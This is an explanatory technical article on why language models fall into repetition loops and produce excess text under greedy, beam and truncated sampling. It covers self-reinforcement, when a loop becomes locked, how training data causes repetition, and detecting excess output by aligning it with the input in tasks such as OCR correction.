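# Repetitive and runaway text from greedy and narrow-beam decoding, and its detection by alignment with the input

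## How a language model writes text, and what excess text looks like

Text degeneration is repetitive, bland or incoherent output from an otherwise capable language model. Its most visible form is the loop, a span of text that the model repeats back to back, often until it reaches a length limit. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to decoding, the procedure that picks each next word from the probabilities a model computes. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over under one decoding procedure but mostly avoided repetition under another.

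Newer models still loop. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) at default settings. When the prompts asked for prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of outputs. When the prompts asked for structured output such as records and lists, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%.

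Excess text, which many papers call overgeneration, is output that corresponds to nothing in the input. It can be a loop, but it can also be an otherwise good sentence.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

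Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the steps. The network first compresses the whole prompt into one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, its logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

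$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to 1, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Even after many repetitions of a loop, the model still gives some probability to every token that would break it.

At each step, the model only produces a list of probabilities for the next token. Separate software chooses a token from that list, appends it to the context, and runs the model again, so each chosen token affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

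The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so in practice everyone adds logarithms:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the output. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "cats are playful." with its full stop. Its score has four terms: the log-probability of "cats" given the input, of "are" given the input and "cats", and so on. No term is ever above zero, so adding a token can only lower the total or leave it where it was.

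### Choosing the next token

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. In an easy case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the token "Paris" has a probability of 0.92 after "The capital of France is", so greedy decoding picks it. The method is fast and has no settings to tune.

Greedy decoding cannot go back and change a token it has chosen, so it can miss a more probable sequence. Take the German sentence "Es zieht", which means "There is a draught" but reads word for word as "It pulls". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the first English token "It" a probability of 0.5 and "There" 0.4. The most probable next token is "pulls" after "It", at 0.4, and "is" after "There", at 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "It" and then "pulls", with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 (log probability −1.61). "There is" has a higher probability of 0.4 × 0.9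 = 0.36 (log probability −1.02).

Beam search would have found the better path, because it keeps the k most probable partial outputs at every step. The number k is the beam width, and a width of 1 is greedy decoding. With a width of 2, both "It" and "There" survive the first step, and "There is" is the most probable after the second. *Neural Text Generation* (Xie, 2017) gives the full procedure. At each step, the search extends every partial output by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results, moves any complete outputs to a separate list, and keeps the k best of the rest. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring complete output.

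Every extra token lowers the sum, so the raw score favours short outputs. Many implementations therefore divide the score by the output's length raised to some power, between 0.6 and 1 according to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*. Beam search works well when the input largely determines the output, as Aboulalaâ notes of translation and speech recognition. However, a wider beam does not always give better text.

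Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each token, with each piece's length equal to the token's probability. The dart hits the most probable token's piece most often, but it sometimes hits the others.

Two settings change the token probabilities before sampling. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature sharpens the probabilities and a high one flattens them. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

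Suppose the text so far is "There is a" and the model considers only three tokens. The settings then do this:

| Setting | "draught" | "draft" | "breeze" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A real vocabulary has a long tail of implausible tokens, and Aboulalaâ puts their combined probability at perhaps 3% per step. Over 500 tokens, sampling without a cut-off is then almost certain to draw at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-p deletes the tail, but on a step where a single token already has probability p or more, it leaves only that token and so makes the same choice as greedy decoding.

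### When the output stops

A language model ends its text by producing a special vocabulary entry, the end token. *Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as one token among the others, with a logit and a probability like any word. Under greedy decoding, the output ends only if the end token is the most probable token at some step. If another token is slightly more probable at every step, the text never ends, even though the model gave a good chance of stopping each time.

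So every practical system adds a length limit, a maximum number of tokens after which the software stops even if the model has not ended the text. The limit saves money but doesn't improve the text, which may break off in the middle of a word.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Stop?*, measured how often code-writing models of that period kept writing after the useful code ended. They collected 2,000 outputs from five models on short programming problems in four languages, with a limit of 300 tokens, and three programmers marked where the useful code ended. Between 59% and 100% of outputs continued past that point, depending on the model and the language. CodeLlama-13B did worst on Python, where all 100 outputs ran to the limit although the useful code averaged 42 tokens. The lowest figure came from a model with extra training on high-quality pairs of problems and solutions. Guo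 and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because the models learned from whole code files, in which one function usually follows another.

### Three kinds of excess text

Suppose recognition software reads a line on a scanned page as "Tlie ferry lcft at nine and reachcd the ifland by noon." A model asked to correct the line should output "The ferry left at nine and reached the island by noon." It can get that whole sentence right and still go wrong in what it writes next.

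A language model can loop, repeating the same text until it reaches the length limit, as in "The ferry left at nine and reached the island by noon. The ferry left at nine and". In a real example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the repeated text is a sentence about a cemetery being a peaceful place. It can also be a single word. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) shows a translation that consists of the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") well over a hundred times.

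The model can invent a continuation: "The ferry left at nine and reached the island by noon. The passengers dined at the harbour inn and returned the next morning." The second sentence is fluent and fits the context, but it isn't on the page. An addition can also be very small. Vasileva and Sim, of the translation company Language Weaver, describe an English sentence about "its" missile programme that was translated into Dutch as North Korea's missile programme. The source sentence names no country, and in some settings the addition would be a diplomatic problem. Inventions are much harder to catch than loops because the output looks fine on its own. The company's automatic quality checker gave some of these translations higher ratings than human translators did.

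A model can also wrap the answer in a comment: "Here is the corrected text: The ferry left at nine and reached the island by noon. I changed 'ifland' to 'island'." Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, found that Llama models did this very systematically, even listing the errors they had fixed. In translation, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, examined eight models from a 2024 competition. When a model added comments, it gave several alternative translations side by side in 83% of cases, mostly for short inputs without enough context to settle the meaning. Briakou and colleagues report that asking for only the translation works quite well.

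In the competition data, the most common departure from a plain translation was a refusal with no translation. A refusal is excess text in the sense that nothing in the source matches it, but removing it leaves an empty output.

Of the three examples, only the loop is degeneration in the strict sense that Holtzman and colleagues gave the word. The sentence about the harbour inn is coherent, and "Here is the corrected text" is what a polite assistant would write, so there is no particular reason to expect decoding settings that prevent loops to prevent a polite preamble. But all three make the output longer than the input warrants, so a single procedure may be able to find them all.

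### Tasks that can be checked against their input

Output can be longer than the input warrants only if the input warrants a particular length. In open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, it does not. If a prompt asks for a tale about a lighthouse keeper, no sentence in the prompt corresponds to any sentence of the tale, and two pages are as legitimate as ten. A loop is still detectable because repetition is visible in the output alone, but an invented continuation is not, because the whole story is invented.

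In other tasks, the output should mirror the input. The clearest example is post-OCR correction, which repairs errors in text produced by optical character recognition (OCR) of scanned pages. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, states that the system should restore the intended words and must not add, remove or modernise anything. Speech transcription and translation are also tasks of this kind. Each stretch of the output should have a counterpart in the input, mostly in the same order and of comparable length, so any stretch without one is suspect.

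Holtzman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between open-ended and "directed" generation, but they count summarisation as directed. A summary depends on its input but does not mirror it, because it deliberately leaves most of it out, so the check described here would not suit summarisation.

The check is stronger when the output shares more with the input. In the eighteenth-century English pages that Kanerva and colleagues used, the OCR text had an average character error rate of 7%, or about seven wrong, missing or extra characters per hundred characters of correct text. A good correction therefore repeats most of its input letter for letter. A translation shares the meaning but few of the letters, and a good translator sometimes adds words, for instance by spelling out an acronym. A transcript's input is audio, which has no letters to match. In all of these tasks, the check finds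 text that should not be there but rarely catches errors that replace the right word. For example, if the model corrects "ifland" to "inland" instead of "island", the output still aligns closely with the input.

### The order of work

Someone with ten thousand scanned pages to correct should start with the decoding settings, because they determine how many outputs loop. The second step is to find faulty outputs with tests that take little enough compute to run on every page, such as checking whether the text ended with an end token or reached the length limit. The third step is alignment, which pairs corresponding parts of the output and input and leaves gaps where a part has no counterpart.

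The gaps show what to repair, often by cutting a preamble or tail and sometimes by running the page again. Fonseca Cacho's EditVeto applies the same idea inside the text. It aligns a model's rewrite with the OCR input character by character, splits the differences into blocks, and has a small second model decide for each block whether to keep the change or restore the original.

The last step is to test the method on pages whose correct text is known, because it can make the text worse. When Fonseca Cacho ran the published outputs of four competition teams through EditVeto, the error rate fell for three but rose for the winning run, from 0.0050 to 0.0065.

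## Why greedy decoding gets stuck in loops

Greedy decoding gets stuck in loops because two effects combine. First, each time a language model repeats a sentence, the probability of repeating it again usually rises. Second, greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so once the repeated sentence is the most probable continuation, it keeps repeating it, even if the model still gives other tokens a reasonable probability. Researchers had measured the first effect by 2022. Chen and Wang formalized the second in 2026 and found that it also holds for some kinds of sampling.

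### Greedy output compared with human text

Holtzman and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large with the openings, at most 40 tokens long, of web documents outside its training data. For each decoding method, they generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row.

| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
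|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling without a cut-off | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. Dividing 1 by it gives the typical probability of a token, which is about 0.08 for the human text and 0.67 for the greedy text, so the greedy text is far more probable than the human text. In human text, predictable words alternate with surprising ones, and the probability rarely stays high for several tokens in a row, whereas in a loop it stays high indefinitely.

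The loops are probable under the model, so searching harder for probable text does not get rid of them. Greedy decoding can miss a more probable sequence, as it did with "There is", but beam search found slightly more probable text and 29% of its passages still ended in a loop. Even that rate is lower than greedy decoding's in large part because beam search produced shorter texts.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that when a phrase is repeated, its probability rises with each copy. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, and even for phrases made of randomly drawn tokens.

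Newer models also loop under greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues had a Llama model write 200 tokens after 50-token openings from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 26.6% of the outputs consisted mostly of one repeated segment, compared with 5.9% under top-p sampling with p = 0.9. The rates are higher for small reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if some 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-following models in the same study looped very little.

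### Each copy makes the next one more probable

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback that Holtzman and colleagues had noticed. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on WikiText-103, where only 0.02% of the human-written sentences repeat the one before. The model often wrote the same sentence twice in a row. One greedy output repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" until the output ended. Across the test set, 14.5% of the sentences and 44.2% of the four-word sequences in greedy outputs were duplicates, compared with 0.01% and 1.1% in human text.

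To study loops without waiting for the model to produce one, researchers repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every word in every copy. With "I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". In the second case, the model's input already contains "I love" followed by "oranges".

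They ran this on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia text, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 "sentences" made of words drawn at random, and averaged three quantities over each set:

- the average probability of a word in the n-th repetition
- the share of words with a higher probability than in the first occurrence
- the share of words, which they called the winner rate, that had gained probability and were also the most probable next word, so that greedy decoding would pick them

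A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words in all three sets. All three measures kept rising as the number of copies grew, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect. It doesn't depend on the sentence making sense, since it also appeared in strings such as "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine".

The average probability of a word levelled off at around 0.6 or below. If every word of a ten-word sentence had a probability of 0.6, sampling would complete another copy of the sentence only 0.6% of the time, because 0.6^10 ≈ 0.006. Greedy decoding would complete another copy every time, since a word with a probability of 0.6 is always the most probable one. Greedy decoding can therefore loop even when the model isn't nearly certain of the next word, as long as the repeated word is the most probable one at each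 step. The winner rate measures how often the repeated word is the most probable.

Xu and colleagues also split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their probability at first occurrence, and the more probable groups reached higher maximum probabilities when repeated. Greedy decoding is therefore an especially bad match for these models, because it picks probable words and so writes the kind of sentence that reinforces itself most strongly. It then picks the top word again at each step of the copy. The same rise appeared in the South Crater output, a loop that the model had produced on its own, where the probability of "located" increased almost without interruption from copy to copy.

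A single different word can be enough to break a loop. Earlier researchers had found that models recover quite well from a repetitive context under sampling, which seems to contradict the self-reinforcement effect. Xu and colleagues explain that the tendency to copy depends on the current sentence beginning the same way as the earlier ones. Once sampling draws a different word, the beginnings no longer match and the tendency weakens.

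An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this. They located the place where each loop in 1,000 outputs began, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The share of greedy outputs that degenerated fell from 26.6% to 10.8%, and under sampling it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. So changing two tokens to other likely choices was enough to avoid many of the loops, though not all.

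Pipis and colleagues report the same build-up in newer models. The probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become more and more lopsided as the text repeats. The researchers also reproduced the build-up in a small model trained to walk through a graph from a start point to a goal, with occasional returns to the start. When they changed the training data so that one walk in a thousand went back and forth forever, the trained model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant. Models therefore seem to learn self-reinforcement from repetitive training text. In line with this, *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) found no such effect in a model trained on text without repetition.

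### How long a loop lasts

Chen and Wang calculate the probability that a loop continues once it has started. During the loop, the context is completely known, because it consists of the earlier text followed by some number of identical copies of the repeated passage. The model's probabilities at each step are therefore fixed, and anyone can obtain them by feeding the model the repeated text, as Xu and colleagues did.

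Take a loop of $L$ tokens. The continuation probability is the probability the model gives to the token that would carry the loop on. Let $d_{n,l}$ be the probability that the decoding method then picks this token at position $l$ after $n$ complete copies. For plain sampling at temperature 1, $d_{n,l}$ is the continuation probability itself. For other methods it can be higher or lower. The chance of completing one more copy is the product over all positions:

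$$Q_n = d_{n,1} \times d_{n,2} \times \dots \times d_{n,L}$$

If $k$ copies are already there, the chance of at least $m$ more is the product of the chances for each copy:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \dots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

This is the ordinary rule for the probability of a sequence, applied to a sequence that repeats. When Chen and Wang checked it by sampling, the loops survived in 78.9% of trials (±1.3 points), compared with the 78.6% given by the formula.

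Suppose a model correcting the ferry page starts to loop on "reached the island by noon", and suppose that each of the five words is one token with a continuation probability of 0.98. The chance of completing another copy is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.904. If it stays at that value, the average number of further copies is

$$Q + Q^2 + Q^3 + \dots = \frac{Q}{1-Q} = \frac{0.904}{0.096} \approx 9.4$$

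So sampling without a cut-off writes about nine more copies, or about 47 tokens, before it leaves the loop. Greedy decoding never leaves the loop, because a token with a probability of 0.98 is always the most likely one. This makes $d$ equal to 1 at every position, so $Q$ is 1 and the product stays at 1 however many copies it covers.

Small changes in the continuation probability matter a great deal, because the loop multiplies them over and over. For the same five-token loop under sampling without a cut-off:

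| Continuation probability per token | Chance of another copy | Average further copies | Chance of 3,000 more looping tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 1.4 | practically zero |
| 0.98 | 0.904 | 9.4 | practically zero |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 199 | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 1,999 | 74% |

The table holds the continuation probability constant, but in real loops each repetition makes the next more likely. A loop can therefore start in the top row and move down, and one that continues past its first few copies is likely to last much longer than its early probabilities suggest.

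Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. The probability of a long repetition includes the chance of entering only once but is multiplied by the chance of staying at every step, so it depends mostly on the chance of staying. For top-p sampling, the chance of staying at each step is the probability of the tokens that continue the loop divided by the total probability of the tokens that top-p keeps. A likely alternative lowers this chance only if top-p keeps that alternative.

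### When the way out disappears

Chen and Wang call a position in a loop locked when the decoding method leaves no chance of any token but the one that continues the loop. Their criteria need only the model's own probabilities:

| Decoding method | A loop position is locked when |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | the loop token is more probable than its strongest rival |
| Top-p sampling, p above 0.5 | the continuation probability is at least p |
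| Min-p sampling with ratio r | the strongest rival is less than r times as probable as the loop token |
| Sampling without a cut-off | never |

Loops continue most easily under greedy decoding, because the loop token only has to be the most probable next token. If it has a probability of 0.40 and the runner-up 0.35, greedy decoding always stays in the loop at that position, while sampling leaves it 60% of the time.

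Top-p sampling locks into a loop when the loop token's probability reaches p, because that token alone then fills the list of tokens to keep. With p = 0.9, a loop token at 0.92 is the only one kept, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. If the loop token is at 0.88, the list needs at least one more token, so the loop can end. This criterion requires p to be above one half because otherwise a different token could fill the list first. With p = 0.4, a loop token at 0.42 and a rival at 0.50, top-p keeps only the rival and the loop ends.

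Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024) point out in *Non-Halting Queries* that top-p sampling behaves as if the temperature were zero once every token of a cycle has a probability above p. Min-p sampling, a newer, related method, has the same weakness. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction r of the top token's, so it keeps only the top token when no other reaches that fraction. These methods cut off the long tail of unlikely tokens, and late in a loop only tokens in that tail can end the repetition.

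Temperature and the order in which the software applies the settings also matter. The Transformers library applies temperature first by default, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities before top-p makes its cut. With a temperature of 0.7 and p = 0.9, a continuation probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position. Chen and Wang found that loops locked earlier on all eleven models they tested with this combination. The llama.cpp program applies top-p first by default, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

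The decoder also can't choose the end token at a locked position, so the text can't stop in the middle of a locked loop even if the model gives stopping a reasonable probability. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves a more general result for recurrent networks, an older design. Any decoding method that discards tokens can produce endless output from a model that would always finish under plain sampling, because the end token may be discarded at every step.

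A loop is permanent only if every position is locked in every later copy. This is why self-reinforcement matters even in greedy decoding. Without it, the loop would end on the first pass if another word were slightly more probable at even one position in the sentence.

### What eleven models do

To find out how often the conditions hold, Chen and Wang tested eleven instruction-following models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They used English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, along with some hand-written dialogue lines, list items and code snippets. They repeated each text up to 200 times and computed the probabilities as the repetitions increased.

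The continuation probabilities climbed steeply over the first few copies, and most then kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical token had odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of continuing the loop on Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the weakest effect, and more than 60 million to 1 on Gemma-2-9B, the model with the strongest. The typical token's probability was above 0.9 after a single copy on every model, but a loop locks only when its least probable token also reaches 0.9. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies before half of the sentences had every token at 0.9 or more.

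Chen and Wang then counted how many of 150 texts were locked throughout the last ten copies. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts were locked, depending on the model, while none were when sampling had no cut-off. The comparison did not include greedy decoding, but its percentages would be at least as high, because it locks every position that top-p 0.9 locks, and others too.

These percentages describe loops that the researchers had kept going by hand. They do not give the share of real loops that become permanent, since a real loop first has to get through its early copies, when some exits are still open. Chen and Wang computed that chance as well, for loops that start with three copies and run to the end of the test under top-p 0.9:

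| Model | Texts locked at the end | Average chance that three copies run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, 7B | 88% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 37% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70% |

The models have similarly bad lock figures, but they differ far more in the last column than in the middle one. On Gemma-2-2B, top-p sampling almost always breaks a loop of three copies before it locks, but on Qwen3-8B it usually fails to.

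A loop can also run to the length limit without being locked. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B write 360 structured outputs each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With each developer's recommended settings, which include a top-p cut-off, 59 of Qwen's outputs and 54 of Llama's looped until they hit the limit. Removing the cut-off while keeping the temperature at 0.6 makes locking impossible, but 53 and 40 outputs still looped to the limit. At temperature 1 without a cut-off, 24 and 0 did.

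The low temperature thus caused much of the looping, particularly on Llama-3.1-8B. The measured chances of escape help explain why. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving the loop during one copy, under plain sampling at temperature 1, ranged from about 1 in 10 on Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,300 on Qwen3-8B. A temperature of 0.6 makes leaving even less likely. At 1 in 6,300, the model would take 6,300 more copies on average to leave the loop, so an output limited to 3,000 tokens would usually end first.

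These experiments all used open-ended continuation, contest problems, structured writing or artificial repetition, not correction of a scanned page. Holtzman and colleagues considered repetition less of a problem when the input tightly determines the output, and the lock criteria may explain why. A model correcting the ferry page has the next line of the page in its context, and the first word of that line should compete strongly with the first word of another copy. The loop can lock only if self-reinforcement outweighs the influence of the page. This is some reason to expect fewer loops, but it doesn't let us estimate how often they occur.

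### Does endless output have to repeat?

A second, much more general argument that greedy decoding ends in a loop doesn't depend on any facts about language. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Suppose the software lets the output run past this limit by always giving the model the most recent tokens and dropping the oldest. Under greedy decoding, the tokens in this window completely determine the next token, and therefore the next window. There are finitely many possible windows, so an output that never ends must eventually return to an earlier window, after which it repeats the same tokens in the same order.

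For example, a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and a window of three tokens has eight possible full windows (aaa, aab, aba and so on). Once the window is full, greedy output must return to an earlier window within eight steps, and from then on it repeats with a period of at most eight tokens.

Pakniyat (2026) proves this in general, in a paper that applies control theory to language models. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reaches a related result for an idealised version of the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. The idealised transformer can distinguish only finitely many inputs, so its output either ends or eventually repeats, and no token appears twice within one period of the repetition. Real loops can contain the same token twice, as the South Crater sentence does with "the" before it starts over, so the idealisation probably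 leaves out something that matters.

Hammouri and colleagues worked out exactly when an observed loop is certain to be endless. Say the output has $b$ tokens before the loop starts, each copy is $c$ tokens long, and the window holds $w$ tokens. At temperature zero, the loop goes on forever if and only if it is still running at token

$$b + c + w$$

A greedy loop is certain to continue once the repeated text has filled the model's window and run for one more copy, because the model's input at each step is then the same as it was one copy earlier, and its output must be the same too. A five-token loop that starts after 200 tokens reaches this point at token 1,229 in a model with a window of 1,024, and at token 128,205 with a window of 128,000. The length limit normally stops an output long before that, so this test will rarely confirm a loop in practice.

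A bounded window also ensures that sampling without a cut-off eventually leaves a loop, though possibly long after any length limit. Chen and Wang point out that such sampling could in theory loop forever, even though no position ever locks, if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough from copy to copy. Once copies fill the whole window, however, the model's input stops changing from one copy to the next, so the chance of leaving stays fixed above zero.

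This argument doesn't explain why loops are short or why they start so early. GPT-2's smallest version has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which makes about $10^{4814}$ possible windows. The argument guarantees a repeat only after that many steps, and the loop could be almost that long. Even a model whose next token was an arbitrary but fixed function of its window would typically write on the order of $10^{2400}$ tokens before returning to an earlier window, by the same arithmetic that makes a shared birthday likely in a group of 23 people. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large at most 40 tokens and let it write at most 200 more. Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages were already looping, even though the model's 1,024-token window never filled and the software had not dropped any tokens.

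## Why loops start in the first place

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why text repeats the first time. Researchers have looked for the cause of the first repetition in the training text, the training objective, and the parts of the network that copy earlier words. The evidence is strongest for the training text. People reuse words and phrases, and models learn to do the same but overdo it. The training text can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained on the same text can behave quite differently, and loops came back with reasoning models after many instruction-following models had mostly stopped producing them.

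### Repetition in the training text

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed human language itself. They analysed a simplified model that looks only at the previous word, and defined the inflow of a word $w$ as the sum of its probabilities after every word $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{inflow}(w) = \sum_{v} P(w \mid v)$$

In English, "the" has a high inflow, meaning that many words, such as "of", "in" and "at", often lead to it. Each time a text returns to the same word, it may continue as it did before and so repeat itself. Fu and colleagues proved an upper limit on repetition that rises with inflow. The limit doesn't show how much repetition occurs, so their experiments matter more than the proof.

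They merged pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries, which lowers the inflow of "in", and trained new models. In open-ended text, 28.6% of the words then belonged to a word pair that occurred more than once in the output, compared with 36.8% for ordinary top-p sampling at p = 0.9 and 91.7% for greedy decoding. In translation between English and German, merging cut the share from 5.1% under greedy decoding to 3.0%, but it also slightly worsened the translation score. The translations were single sentences, so they had less room for repetition, but the gap between 91.7% and 5.1% under greedy decoding is so large that the source sentence probably also helps to prevent repetition.

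Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked at the training text more directly in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and legal documents, sorted the text in each by its share of duplicate word pairs, and cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

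Sorting text by repetitiveness also sorts it by subject and style, so this result alone doesn't prove that repetition is the cause. A second experiment kept the text the same. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, and during training Li and colleagues hid a random 60% of the repeated phrases from it. The model still had to predict every word, but it often couldn't do so by copying. As a control, they hid an equal number of random words. The results for WikiText-103 under greedy decoding were:

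| Training method | Duplicate word pairs in the output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| (Human text) | 3.6% | |

This is the best causal evidence for any of the accounts, and the result held on the two other collections tested. The last column shows that the model predicts real text less well without its tendency to copy, because real text often reuses words.

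Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text to see why the pairs repeated. Almost half repeated for grammatical reasons, about a quarter because of the text's subject, and about a quarter because the language has few ways to say something ("pair of", for example). Hiding the earlier occurrence from the model clearly affected only the subject words, which became much less probable. An article about generals keeps mentioning generals, so a model predicts the text better if it makes words like these more probable after their first appearance.

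The same explanation accounts for part of the improvement in later models. Under greedy decoding, 47.8% of the word pairs produced by Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, were duplicates. The figure fell to 15.1% after further training on a standard set of instructions and answers, but rose to 54.1% when Li and colleagues instead used instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive. So learning to follow instructions did not by itself reduce repetition, and the type of training text mattered more.

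They also tested the inflow account. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which made up 31.1% of the training words, lowered the duplicate share from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that also repeated, 8.1% of the words, lowered it nearly as much, to 43.6%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%. High inflow therefore seems to matter mainly in pairs that also repeat.

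### The training objective

Standard training, called maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) that this objective is itself at fault, for two reasons. It improves the probabilities of all tokens, while greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first. It also trains the model to predict one token at a time after human text, so the model is never trained to continue its own output, where small errors accumulate.

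Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for probability given to the wrong tokens. For each position the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log p(\text{correct token}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

where $c$ runs over the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model that has already written "island" gives it a probability of 0.6 at a position where it doesn't belong. With $\alpha = 1$, this adds $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it would add only 0.05, and at 0.98 it would add 3.9.

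In a second version of the method, the model continues a text greedily for 100 tokens, and training penalizes each token that belongs to a repeated phrase. Welleck and colleagues used it for only 1,500 training updates after the first version. The share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8% under greedy decoding and from 52.3% to 1.3% under beam search with a width of 10, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers chose the new model's text over the old model's in 82% of comparisons.

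Two models can therefore predict text about equally well but differ enormously in how much they repeat. The penalty's success doesn't show what causes repetition, though, because the penalty targets repetition directly and would probably reduce it whatever the cause. The hidden-phrase models of Li and colleagues also lost most of their repetition while keeping the ordinary objective, so whether maximum likelihood training produces loops depends at least partly on the data.

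Li and colleagues further argued that such penalties work because they stop the model from learning repetition. Their own figures support this only partly, because much of the benefit didn't depend on targeting repetition. A method related to unlikelihood training, which penalizes words that have already appeared, cut duplicate word pairs from 47.1% to 12.5%. Penalizing only the words that actually repeat gave 17.5%. Penalizing an equally large random selection of earlier words still gave 23.0%, about half the original rate.

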